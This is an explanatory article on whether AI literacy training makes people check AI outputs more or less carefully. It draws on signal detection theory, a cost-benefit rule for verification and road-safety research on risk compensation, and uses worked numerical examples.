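# Does AI literacy training make people more or less careful with what AI tells them?

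## What AI literacy training is, and how carefulness is measured

AI literacy training is any lesson, course or text that teaches people how AI systems work, how to use them and how to judge their outputs. Schools, universities, employers and governments offer it. The US Department of Labor, for example, runs a free one-week course entirely by text message. One reason for the training is that people who know AI systems make mistakes should be harder to mislead. But it could also make people less careful, because someone who understands a tool may feel safe enough to stop checking its output. This would be a form of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one feels better protected.

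Suppose an employee in a purchasing department finishes a two-hour AI course on Monday. On Tuesday she asks a chatbot to compare three suppliers, and it returns an eight-page report with a table, a recommendation and one wrong delivery cost. She may read the report more slowly than she would have before the course. She may skim it because she has learned to write good prompts and trusts the result. Or she may spend the same ten minutes as always but go straight to the figures, because she has learned that chatbots state false numbers as fluently as true ones. Checking more is different from checking better, so timing her would not show whether she found the wrong delivery cost.

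How tidy the report looks may also affect how carefully people check it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of skilled use in 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week. About 12% of the conversations produced a document, code or another finished product. Users in these conversations directed Claude more, and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than users in other conversations. But they were also 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. The logs contain only what people typed, so a user who compared the delivery cost with an old invoice would look like one who never checked. Still, people can direct an AI system well without checking its work.

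### What the courses teach

Academics usually define AI literacy as a set of competencies for understanding, using, evaluating, communicating about and collaborating with AI. That is how *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) summarises the definition from Long and Magerko (2020) and Ng and colleagues (2021). The Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* (February 2026) defines it more briefly as the competencies that let people "use and evaluate AI technologies responsibly". Both definitions cover three kinds of teaching that could affect carefulness quite differently.

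Lessons on how models work explain that a chatbot generates text from statistical patterns in its training data, that the same question can produce different answers, and that some answers are hallucinations, meaning false statements stated confidently. Lessons on getting good results teach people to supply context, specify a format and refine the answer over several rounds. A course made up mostly of these lessons is a fluency programme, whose main aim is confident, frequent and skilled use. Lessons on checking teach people to compare claims with trusted sources and to look for missing steps or faulty logic. In one exercise from Anthropic, learners build a checklist of five to eight questions for one kind of work, starting from the ways that work usually goes wrong.

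Real courses combine these elements. The Department of Labor warns about hallucinations in its unit on how AI works, and expects the same unit to support "more confident and accurate use". The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* (2026) presents a school framework, written with the OECD, meant to prepare young people to engage with AI "confidently and responsibly". *AI Literacy* (2026) compared four official frameworks and found that all of them combined proficient use, evaluation of outputs and responsible use. The official aims therefore include both confidence and caution, but an hour of teaching won't necessarily produce both.

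A finding that "AI literacy" changed behaviour is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what people learned. An hour of training in prompt writing would not obviously help the employee catch a wrong delivery cost. If the hour covered how language models work, the employee would have a reason to doubt the report but might not know where to look for errors. Checking is also hard to teach. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* cites several studies in which learners struggled to evaluate outputs systematically. The think tank interface found no published evidence that any programme achieves what the literacy article of the EU's AI Act requires.

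### Terms for careful and careless use

Vigilance is how readily and how well a person looks for errors in an AI output before acting on it. A cook who questions "four tablespoons of salt" in a chatbot's recipe before adding it is vigilant. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, such as when a traveller goes to the station for a train the chatbot made up. Underreliance is rejecting an output that is right, such as when a student rewrites a correct translation because a machine produced it.

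Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, however much or little a person trusts the system. The traveller may have had little faith in the chatbot but been in a hurry. Trust influences whether people intend to rely on a system, but time pressure and workload also affect what they do.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other available evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a driver might follow the satnav past a "road closed" sign. Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less than its real error rate warrants. It usually develops more slowly, after a long period of reliable service. An office manager might read every AI-written meeting summary in January but forward them unread by June, although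 the summaries contain as many mistakes as before. Training the manager may fix only part of this. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) attributes automation bias to motivation, the organisation and the context of work, as well as the system's design.

Trust in an AI system is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability on the task. A lawyer shows calibrated trust by accepting a chatbot's grammar corrections without checking them but looking up every case it cites. Irlenbusch (2026) points out in *Human Trust in AI* that usage figures alone can't show whether trust is calibrated, because the same behaviour is sensible with one system and reckless with another. Accepting 95% of outputs is reasonable when about 95% are right and the errors are hard to spot, but careless when a third are wrong and the errors are obvious.

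Accepting a single error from an AI does not prove that a person was careless. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, uses an example from Fok and Weld in which a person who is right 60% of the time works with a system that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the system, she has chosen well, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

This is also why lower trust in AI is not a measure of vigilance. People who distrust AI may not act on that distrust, as with the hurried traveller. If they do, they may reject right and wrong outputs alike. An employee who leaves a course believing that chatbots are unreliable is no better able to tell which number in her table is wrong.

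### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, pulls the two apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a way to think about people who oversee AI. The signal, here, is an error in the output. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Rejecting a right output is a false alarm. Two proportions then describe the checker:

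H = wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs

F = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

The standard model assumes that every output raises some amount of doubt. Wrong outputs raise more doubt on average, but the two sets of doubts form overlapping bell curves of equal width, so some sound answers look fishy and some bad ones look fine. The checker rejects whatever raises more doubt than her threshold. From H and F one can work out both how far apart the curves are and where she has put the threshold:

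d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that when d′ is zero, the person cannot tell signal from noise. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the curves. A high value means she needs a lot of doubt before rejecting anything, and a negative value means she rejects readily.

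An invented example shows why both numbers matter. Ruth and Omar each check 100 chatbot answers, 20 of them wrong. Before training, each rejects 10 of the wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. H is 0.50 and F is 0.10, so d′ is 0 + 1.28 = 1.28 and c is 0.64. They then take different courses and check 100 new answers, again with 20 wrong.

| | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | d′ | c | Correct decisions (of 100) |
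|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before training | 10 | 8 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 82 |
| Ruth, after training | 16 | 26 | 1.30 | −0.19 | 70 |
| Omar, after training | 16 | 8 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 88 |

Ruth has only become more suspicious. Her d′ is unchanged, apart from rounding to whole answers, but her threshold, c, has dropped. Omar has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. His c also falls somewhat, because the midpoint shifts when the curves move apart, but he rejects no more right answers than before. Both courses would score equally well on a test that counted only wrong answers accepted, since Ruth and Omar each let through four errors instead of ten. But Ruth now makes fewer correct decisions than before the course, and fewer than the 80 she would make by accepting every answer unread.

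That does not make her course worthless. She catches six more errors at the price of 18 more needless rejections, which is a good bargain wherever a missed error costs more than three times as much as a false alarm. A wrong drug dose probably qualifies, and a clumsy line in a party invitation does not. In the standard model, the threshold that minimises total cost is

best c = ln[(share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

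If 80 answers in 100 are right and a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the bracket equals 1 and the best threshold is 0. If the chatbot improves until only 2 answers in 100 are wrong, the best threshold at Ruth's original d′ rises to about 1.95, so she should reject far fewer answers. A course that teaches a fixed level of suspicion will therefore go out of date as models improve, whereas better discrimination stays useful.

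Among people with no special training in checking AI, poor discrimination seems to be the larger problem. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's first answer, people kept their answer in 80% of cases where the AI was wrong, but also in 66% of cases where it was right, so the first figure alone is not evidence of vigilance. Treating the pooled 80% as H and 66% as F gives a d′ of only about 0.4 and a threshold of about −0.6. Berger and colleagues count following right advice as the hit, so their threshold has the opposite sign, but d′ is the same.

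Many of these people would have done worse if they had trusted the AI less. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by taking more of its advice. The AI systems in these studies gave short verdicts or probabilities, so the figures may not apply to someone reading an eight-page report.

### What the usual measures can and cannot show

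Many evaluations of training rely on questionnaires. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) used the Meta AI Literacy Scale, on which people rate themselves along nine dimensions that include applying, understanding and detecting AI. A higher score after a course shows that people feel more capable, which would be true of Omar but also of someone whom the course had only made overconfident. Self-ratings can also be very inaccurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who solved logic problems with a chatbot's help overestimated their own scores by about four points.

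Stated trust has a similar weakness. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. People may rate a system highly because it agrees with them. Lower trust after a course is an improvement if the trainees had expected too much of the system, but researchers cannot tell from the rating alone whether that was the case.

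Acceptance of wrong advice is much closer to the harm that training should prevent. It should be reported with the false alarm rate, the share of correct advice that people reject, to account for cases like Ruth's. Researchers often leave that rate out. Of the 22 experiments, 13 reported overreliance as a separate measure, and only 8 reported underreliance. Sixteen used overall accuracy, which mixes the person's skill with the machine's. Anyone who accepts everything from a system that is right 80% of the time will score 80%.

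A person who repeats an AI's mistake might have made it alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that one cannot infer reliance when the person's first answer already matched the AI's. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants therefore answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. This design makes the AI's influence visible, but it differs from office work. The purchasing employee never writes her own supplier report before reading the chatbot's, and having to commit to an answer may itself make people more careful. Most of the experiments (20 of 22) also used novices.

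Time spent checking and clicks on sources measure effort. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking such behaviour alongside other measures, since heavy reliance with little verification is a warning sign. Checking time alone is ambiguous, because the employee can spend ten minutes improving the prose and leave the wrong cost in place, while a colleague who recalculates the table finds the error in two. Passi and colleagues report that people often take the fluency, length and speed of an output as signs of accuracy, so they may spend their effort on the wrong pages. Checking time is most informative when reported with d′. If a course doubles checking time but d′ stays the same, trainees are working harder without getting better at telling correct output from incorrect output.

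The best available test uses seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed on purpose among AI outputs to see whether the checker finds them. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a strict procedure for testing AI models that can be adapted to people. The evaluator establishes the truth beforehand, predicts what a competent system should notice, keeps a matched control, shows the model a controlled change and locates any divergence. In the human version, a person gets some reports with a planted error and some matched clean copies, and has to point to whatever is wrong. The clean copies matter as much as the faulty ones, because without them false alarms can't be counted. Asking for the location also prevents people from getting credit for guessing that a report is faulty without finding the error. To test the effect of training, researchers can give trainees and an untrained comparison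 group the same mixture of sound and faulty reports and compare the groups' d′.

People who know that a test contains seeded errors will probably look harder than they normally do. Small tests are also noisy. Someone who truly catches 80% of errors will usually catch between 13 and 19 in a set of 20. If she catches all 20, z(H) is infinite and the analyst has to apply a correction. Long chatbot answers are hard to score for another reason, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe at length. A reader may accept one claim, reject the next and adopt the framing of the whole answer without noticing, so her response doesn't fit either "accept" or "reject". Scoring each factual claim separately helps with a supplier report, but much less with career advice, where nobody can say in advance which answer is right.

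Finding an error does not by itself prevent harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by how much it reduces harm, which depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether she can intervene effectively. An employee with a good d′ can still end up with a bad supplier if she spots the wrong delivery cost after her manager has signed the contract.

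## Three views of what training does to checking

Researchers disagree about how a course would change the way the purchasing employee reads her supplier report. Some expect her to check it more closely, some expect her to check it less, and others doubt that the course will change much, since on Tuesday she faces the same eight pages and the same deadline with or without it.

### Training makes people check more

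On this view, people rely too much on AI because they hold false beliefs about it. Someone who thinks a chatbot copies its figures from a database has little reason to question a delivery cost given to the cent. Once she learns that the chatbot produces the number the same way as the rest of the sentence, she has a reason to look it up.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which users relied too heavily on language models and did not know how the outputs could be flawed. For example, a model's explanation of its answer can be inconsistent or misdescribe how the model reached that answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that AI literacy efforts could correct such misconceptions. They would also like simpler reports of how well models perform, since an ordinary user can learn little from a score of 85% on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, about how well a model will answer her question.

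Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) similarly conclude in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that training can reduce automation bias, along with better design and procedures. They studied incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. From the Tesla case, they conclude that gaps between what users think a system can do and what it can do contribute to the bias. CSET, the Georgetown University think tank that published the report, therefore recommends qualification standards for how well users understand these systems.

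*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public, and found the military group better calibrated and less prone to automation bias. It concludes that AI-specific training can lower the risk, and that biases that political scientists have often treated as innate may respond to education. But people at West Point differ from the public in many ways besides their AI training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that training.

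Many educators want students to check AI output selectively rather than check everything more. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) calls calibrated trust "a learnable and teachable competency", and has students match their checking to the way each tool tends to fail. For example, they look up every reference from a general-purpose chatbot, because chatbots often invent references. It argues that students who check all outputs equally hard waste time and fail to develop an expert's judgement. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) likewise holds that students with higher AI literacy use AI as much as others do but put more of that use into verification and critical evaluation. There is also some experimental support from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), in which a literacy lesson improved how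 students regulated their use of a chatbot in a science task.

This is a stronger position than "warn people and they will be careful". After a lesson on where chatbots fail, the employee knows to start with the delivery costs, whereas a general warning gives her a reason to worry about all eight pages. Research on trust shows a similar difference. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarises studies in which people with AI expertise knew more about the limits of generated text, people with high trust in automation accepted outputs with less scrutiny, and people with low trust needlessly dismissed correct information.

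### Training makes people check less

The worry here is risk compensation, in which people adjust their behaviour until the danger returns to a level they are used to. The geographer John Adams compared this to a thermostat. A course can make the purchasing employee feel safer in two ways. She may believe that she would now spot a bad figure while skimming, and she may believe that her better prompts produce fewer bad figures. Either belief is a reason to skip the comparison with the suppliers' price lists. She would see this as skill rather than carelessness, because she thinks being good at using AI means getting through more reports in less time.

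"Higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence," says Robin Welsch, a professor at Aalto University in Finland, in the university's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, adding that one would have expected the opposite. Welsch still considers AI literacy important, but suspects that it is often too technical to help people work well with AI. The remark rests on the logic-problem experiment that Koch describes and on a second one like it. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) found that participants who knew more about the technology were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

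However, nobody in those experiments took a course. Participants rated their own AI literacy, and people who rate their test answers highly may also rate their knowledge of AI highly. People can also overestimate their scores even if they check ChatGPT's answers, although most participants asked it only once per question and often accepted its answer.

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a mechanism that could connect the two. People normally notice that they are out of their depth when the work becomes hard and they get stuck, reread the question and start to doubt themselves. An instant, fluent answer removes those signals, so nothing prompts them to stop and check. A fluency programme could strengthen the effect, since people who write better prompts get more polished answers. But the review finds the problem especially among novices,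 which weakens the case for blaming training, since training is supposed to move people beyond that stage.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) offers a way to reconcile this with the more hopeful view. In its study of national security decisions, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to using algorithms. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. If people follow this curve as they learn, a two-hour course could take a wary beginner to the point where automation bias is greatest, and a longer course could take her past it. But the study compared people with different backgrounds, so it doesn't show that any one person changes this way as they learn.

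Confidence can also help people check. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for health-care safety staff, cites research in which people who were confident in their own decisions were less prone to automation bias. A nurse who is sure of her own dose calculation, for example, is more likely to overrule a machine that disagrees with it. Course designers should worry about people's confidence in the tool, or in their ability to notice its mistakes without looking for them. A course that made the employee surer of her own knowledge of delivery costs might well make her more likely to catch the tool's mistakes.

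### Training matters little beside the task and the tool

Checking takes effort, and most checks find no errors. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable result of how people think. People weigh the effort of checking, or of doing the task themselves, against what they would gain by getting it right. That is why they rarely use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss, although they may send one to a friend.

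To test this, Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. Overreliance fell when the AI's explanation made checking its answer much easier than solving the maze alone, and also when correct answers paid more. The same reasoning explains why explanations did not reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. Reading a long explanation to check an answer about a short passage saves no effort over reading the passage itself, and many people will do neither. The maze experiments show that changing the effort or reward involved can affect checking without training, but they did not compare these changes with training.

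Older research on automation addresses training more directly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies of automated and decision support systems, found that both beginners and experts become complacent and that simple practice does not overcome this. Complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do in most offices. The review also concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is the strongest statement of this view in the literature, but it predates chatbots by more than a decade, and training might still reduce the bias without preventing it.

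More recent work supports the same view. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises evidence that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. Making AI advice slower or harder to use can reduce reliance, but people then rely less on good advice as well as bad, as Ruth did after her course. Ibrahim and colleagues, who favour education, accept that it may have diminishing returns when AI systems encourage overreliance. They also point out that a more capable AI makes mistakes that are harder to detect. A well-taught employee could compare a dozen delivery costs and still miss the wrong one if it looks exactly like the right ones.

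### One rule for all three

The purchasing employee has skimmed the report and has to decide whether to compare its figures with the price lists. She knows that the check will take a few minutes and that an error could take much longer to sort out. Checking is worthwhile, as she sees it, when

p × (1 − s) × q × L > c

- p is the chance, as she believes, that the report contains a serious error.
- s is the chance, as she believes, that she would notice the error without a deliberate check.
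- q is the chance that a deliberate check would find an error she had not noticed.
- L is the cost of an error that she misses.
- c is the cost of the check.

The left side is the average amount a deliberate check saves, which must exceed the check's cost. A share p of reports contain an error, and skimming would miss a share 1 − s of those errors. Deliberate checks would find a share q of the errors skimming missed, and each one found saves L. Multiplying these gives the average saving per check, p(1 − s)qL.

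The rule condenses the choice that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for AI agents that pass work along a chain. A more thorough check is worthwhile if the extra resources it uses are worth no more than the loss it is expected to prevent. The paper also cautions that a check can only remove errors already in the work. Even a perfect check of every delivery cost would not help the employee if she then typed the wrong supplier into the order form.

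Few people do this arithmetic, but some reason in a similar way. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) was more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would matter more (a higher L), if the participant was less able to judge the answer from their own knowledge (a lower s), and if it seemed less logical (a higher p). Only a quarter of the participants described adjusting their checks to the consequences of an error. Others went by whether an answer seemed strange, which is a poor way to catch a wrong delivery cost that looks normal.

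Suppose that a missed error leads to 50 minutes of phone calls and corrections for the employee, and that a check takes 3 minutes and finds 80% of the errors she would otherwise miss. The table shows how a course could change her decision.

| Situation | p | s | c (minutes) | What a check saves (minutes) | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 0.10 | 0.2 | 3 | 3.2 | Yes |
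| She feels better at noticing errors | 0.10 | 0.4 | 3 | 2.4 | No |
| She also expects more errors | 0.15 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.6 | Yes |
| She expects no more errors, but checking is quicker | 0.10 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 | Yes |

Before the course, she checks because she expects a check to save 3.2 minutes and it takes only 3. The course teaches her about typical AI mistakes, and afterwards she thinks she would notice 40% of errors at a glance instead of 20%. She still believes that 10% of reports contain an error, but she now expects a check to save only 2.4 minutes, so she stops checking. To keep her checking, the course would also have to convince her that more than 12.5% of reports contain an error. Before the course, that threshold was about 9.4%.

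Quicker checks would get her to start checking deliberately again, but being better at finding errors would not be enough by itself. Even if her checks found every error, each would save an average of 0.10 × 0.6 × 1 × 50 = 3.0 minutes, which is exactly the time it takes. A lesson that teaches her to go straight to the figures could cut that time from 3 minutes to 2, and so could a chatbot that links each delivery cost to the price list it came from. People who believe in teaching and people who believe in better tools could agree on making checks quicker, since both approaches can lower c.

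So far the rule has left out false alarms. Suppose that one in ten checks of a sound report leads her to search for an error that isn't there, and that each search takes 5 minutes. With 90% of reports sound, that adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45 minutes to the average check. A check then takes 3.45 minutes in total, more than the 3.2 minutes it was worth before the course, so even then she would have had no reason to check. Someone who is poor at telling right figures from wrong ones therefore has less reason to check, and getting better at it could make her more willing to check as well as more accurate.

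Her beliefs may also be wrong without her finding out. Suppose the course has raised only her confidence, so that she still notices just 20% of errors at a glance. In 100 reports, 10 have an error. She misses 1.6 of them on average with checks and 8 without. But skipping the checks saves 300 minutes, so the total time she loses to checks and missed errors rises only from 380 minutes to 400. Five times as many errors get through, and the extra 20 minutes over 100 reports is far too little for her to notice.

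The rule covers a single decision, but people make hundreds and watch their colleagues make more. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly chose between solving a task alone, accepting an AI's answer and verifying it. They learned an answer's true quality only when they verified it, and accepting it unchecked gave them a weaker and more favorable impression. If that is realistic, an employee who stops checking because she feels skilled also stops getting the evidence that could correct her.

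In the simulation, overreliance depended mostly on how difficult the task was and how good the AI was. Biswas gave the best-connected people very high trust at the start, but this hardly changed the result as long as everyone learned from outcomes. The effect of a course that changed only people's starting beliefs might fade in the same way. Seeing others accept answers unchecked had a much larger effect, raising the overreliance score from about 0.3 to 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. Making other people's checks visible reversed this effect. Biswas chose the assumptions behind these results, so they show what could happen in an office but not how often it happens.

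### Where the views disagree

Training makes people careless only if they feel safer and act on that feeling. The rule suggests that this will happen mainly in routine work, where a check is barely worth the trouble. If a missed error wasted 500 minutes instead of 50, the same rise in s would cut the value of a check from 32 minutes to 24, and the employee would go on checking. An offset is therefore more likely to be found in ordinary reports and emails than in operating theatres. People who think that training raises vigilance expect no offset, or one too small to cancel the effect of knowing that AI makes mistakes. Research on road safety, sport and medicine can show how often people respond to protection by taking more risks. But a good AI course, unlike a helmet, also warns people, in effect, that the danger is greater than they thought.

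A second disagreement concerns confidence and skill. If the employee's estimate of s rises from 0.2 to 0.4, this is harmless as long as she really does notice twice as many errors. The danger is that her confidence rises before her skill does. A ten-minute demonstration of hallucinations makes everyone in the room feel alert, but learning to notice an odd delivery cost may take months of handling deliveries. Before and after a course, researchers could ask trainees how many of 20 seeded errors they expect to find, then count how many they do find. The gap between the two numbers should narrow if training works as its supporters hope, but widen if it creates a false sense of safety, especially after a fluency programme. People who stress workload and the effort of checking need not predict either result, because they doubt that the gap has much effect on how people check when they are busy.

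A course can raise p without improving discrimination (d′), leaving people merely more suspicious, as Ruth was. Supporters of training need d′ to rise. Critics who fear overconfidence could still be right if it does, because people might get better at finding errors when they look but also look less often. A classroom test that orders everyone to inspect every answer would miss this, so the test has to let people decide for themselves whether to check.

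Supporters of training also assume, though they seldom say so, that people underestimate how often AI is wrong. Correct beliefs lead to more checking only if that is true. Berger and colleagues found people rejecting a great deal of correct advice, and the truth would give those people a reason to reject less. Suppose the employee's chatbot makes a serious error in only 2% of reports. At her original s, a check would save 0.64 minutes but take 3. To keep her checking by changing p alone, a course would have to mislead her into believing that errors were nearly five times as common as they are, and she would probably find out after a few weeks of clean reports.

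That is why performance at work matters more than performance in class. Trainees taking a test expect errors and usually have nothing else to do, while at work errors may be rare and other tasks interrupt. If checking depends on correct knowledge, trained people should still catch more errors at work than untrained colleagues. If it depends on effort and attention, an advantage seen in class should shrink as the workload grows and errors become rarer, and return when someone makes checking easier. If it depends on how safe people feel, trained people might do worse than untrained ones, with the largest losses among those who feel most skilled.

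### When less checking is the right choice

A drop in checking is not bad in itself. If the employee's firm buys a better chatbot and the true error rate falls from 10% to 5%, a check takes 3 minutes and saves an average of 1.6. Over 100 reports, she would spend 340 minutes on checks and missed errors if she kept checking everything, and 200 minutes on missed errors if she stopped. A course that told her about the improvement should therefore lead her to check less.

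The same is true if the course has really made her better at spotting errors. Suppose she now notices 40% of errors while skimming, as she believes. Without checks she misses 6 errors in 100 reports, compared with 1.6 when she checked everything before the course. But the total time she loses to checks and missed errors has fallen from 380 minutes to 300, because she no longer spends 300 minutes on checks. Someone who counted only missed errors would wrongly conclude that the training had backfired. For the same reason, the main measure in Biswas's simulation is regret, which is what a person loses compared with the best choice she could have made given accurate odds.

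For these calculations to be right, L has to include the time an error wastes for everyone. If each wrong order also wastes 50 minutes of a colleague's time, the true loss is 100 minutes. Even though the employee is now better at spotting errors, dropping the checks would then raise the total time lost on 100 reports from 420 minutes to 600. Dropping them would still make sense to her because she counts only her own time. A course could correct that by showing her whose time her mistakes waste, and a manager could do it by holding her accountable for them.

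The rule also leaves out what she learns from a check that finds no errors. Even if she has good reason to stop checking every report, she can still compare one in twenty with the price lists. At 3 minutes a check, this takes 15 minutes per 100 reports and gives her a chance of noticing if the next version of the chatbot is worse at delivery costs.

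## Do people use up safety gains by taking more risk?

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from roads, where safety devices arrive on known dates and governments count the deaths. Researchers can also look at pedestrians, who gain nothing from a driver's seat belt but face more danger if it makes the driver careless. These studies do not involve AI, but they show how much of a safety gain people tend to lose by taking more risk, and in what circumstances.

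### Peltzman's argument and Wilde's

In the 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windshields and energy-absorbing steering columns. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks. He treated driving as a choice between safety and "driving intensity", which includes speed, thrills and recklessness. A belt makes a crash less likely to kill the driver, so driving faster adds less danger than it used to, and she drives faster. This offsets some of the belt's protection, but the theory does not specify how much, so she is not necessarily in more danger than before she had the belt.

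Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1972. He used the years before the rules to project how many people would have died without them, allowing for income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reports that Peltzman concluded the rules had not lowered the death rate. He also found that harm had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and that accidents that damaged property had become more common.

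That conclusion depends on the projection being accurate. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited other research in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. A reanalysis of Peltzman's data found many errors, and his model failed to predict death rates even for years before the rules. Crandall and Graham (1984), also reviewed by Vrolix, extended the data to 1981 and accounted for truck traffic, car weight and types of road. They found signs of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars.

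The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. In his account, which appears in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), people have a target level of risk that depends on what they expect to gain and lose by being careful. They adjust their behaviour until the risk they feel matches that target. People therefore drive faster in safer cars, and accidents per hour on the road return to their old level unless the target changes.

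Wilde applied this to education as well as engineering. He argued that skill makes people able to be safer, but they use it to work faster or produce more. If he is right, a course that made the purchasing employee twice as good at spotting errors would lead her to rush through more reports, until she missed as many errors an hour as before.

His best-known example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Road deaths fell sharply because drivers expected danger and took great care, then returned to their old level within about two years. This is good evidence that caution follows perceived danger and fades when the danger proves smaller than people feared. The caution produced by an alarming lesson about hallucinations might fade in the same way. But the example is weak evidence that people have a fixed target level of risk, since the roads were back to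 normal and people were driving as usual.

The long-run record is harder for Wilde to explain. He observed that accidents per kilometre had fallen greatly during the twentieth century, while accidents per head of population had not. But US road deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, and vehicle safety standards accounted for most of the drop. Wilde could reply that Americans had come to accept less risk. Nobody could check that reply, because his theory provides no way to measure the level of risk people accept, an objection Vrolix takes from the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik.

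Wilde has better evidence for his claims about motives. He cites a review of workplace programmes in which every study found that incentives or feedback improved safety, at least in the short term. But incentives and feedback would have this effect whether or not people have a fixed target level of risk.

### Measuring the offset

The offset is the share of a safety measure's expected benefit that is lost because people behave less carefully:

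real benefit = expected benefit × (1 − offset)

*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) uses the same formula with the sign of the offset reversed. The expected benefit is what the measure would achieve if no one changed their behavior. If engineers expect new brakes to prevent 12 severe crashes a year in a taxi fleet, but the brakes prevent only 9, the offset is 1 − 9/12 = 0.25.

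| Severe crashes with the new brakes | Real benefit | Offset | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 15 | −0.25 | Drivers became more careful |
| 88 | 12 | 0 | Drivers behaved as before |
| 91 | 9 | 0.25 | Drivers used up a quarter of the gain |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | Drivers used up all of it |
| 103 | −3 | 1.25 | The brakes backfired |

Peltzman's estimate for the US car safety rules amounts to an offset of about 1, meaning that riskier driving cancelled roughly all of the safety gain. Wilde expects an offset of 1 in the long run for any measure that doesn't change the level of risk people are willing to accept.

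The offsets in the last column of the table are correct only if the engineers predicted correctly. If the brakes could never have prevented more than 9 crashes, the formula would still give an offset of 0.25, even though no driver had changed their behavior. A smaller benefit than predicted therefore doesn't prove risk compensation. Researchers also need evidence that people behaved differently or that harm increased among those the measure doesn't protect.

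Evans and Herman came close to measuring an offset directly. They had drivers wait at a crossing in a car with adjustable acceleration, and recorded the last moment each driver would still pull out in front of an oncoming car. Stronger acceleration gave the drivers an extra safety margin of 0.50 seconds, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, an offset of 0.74.

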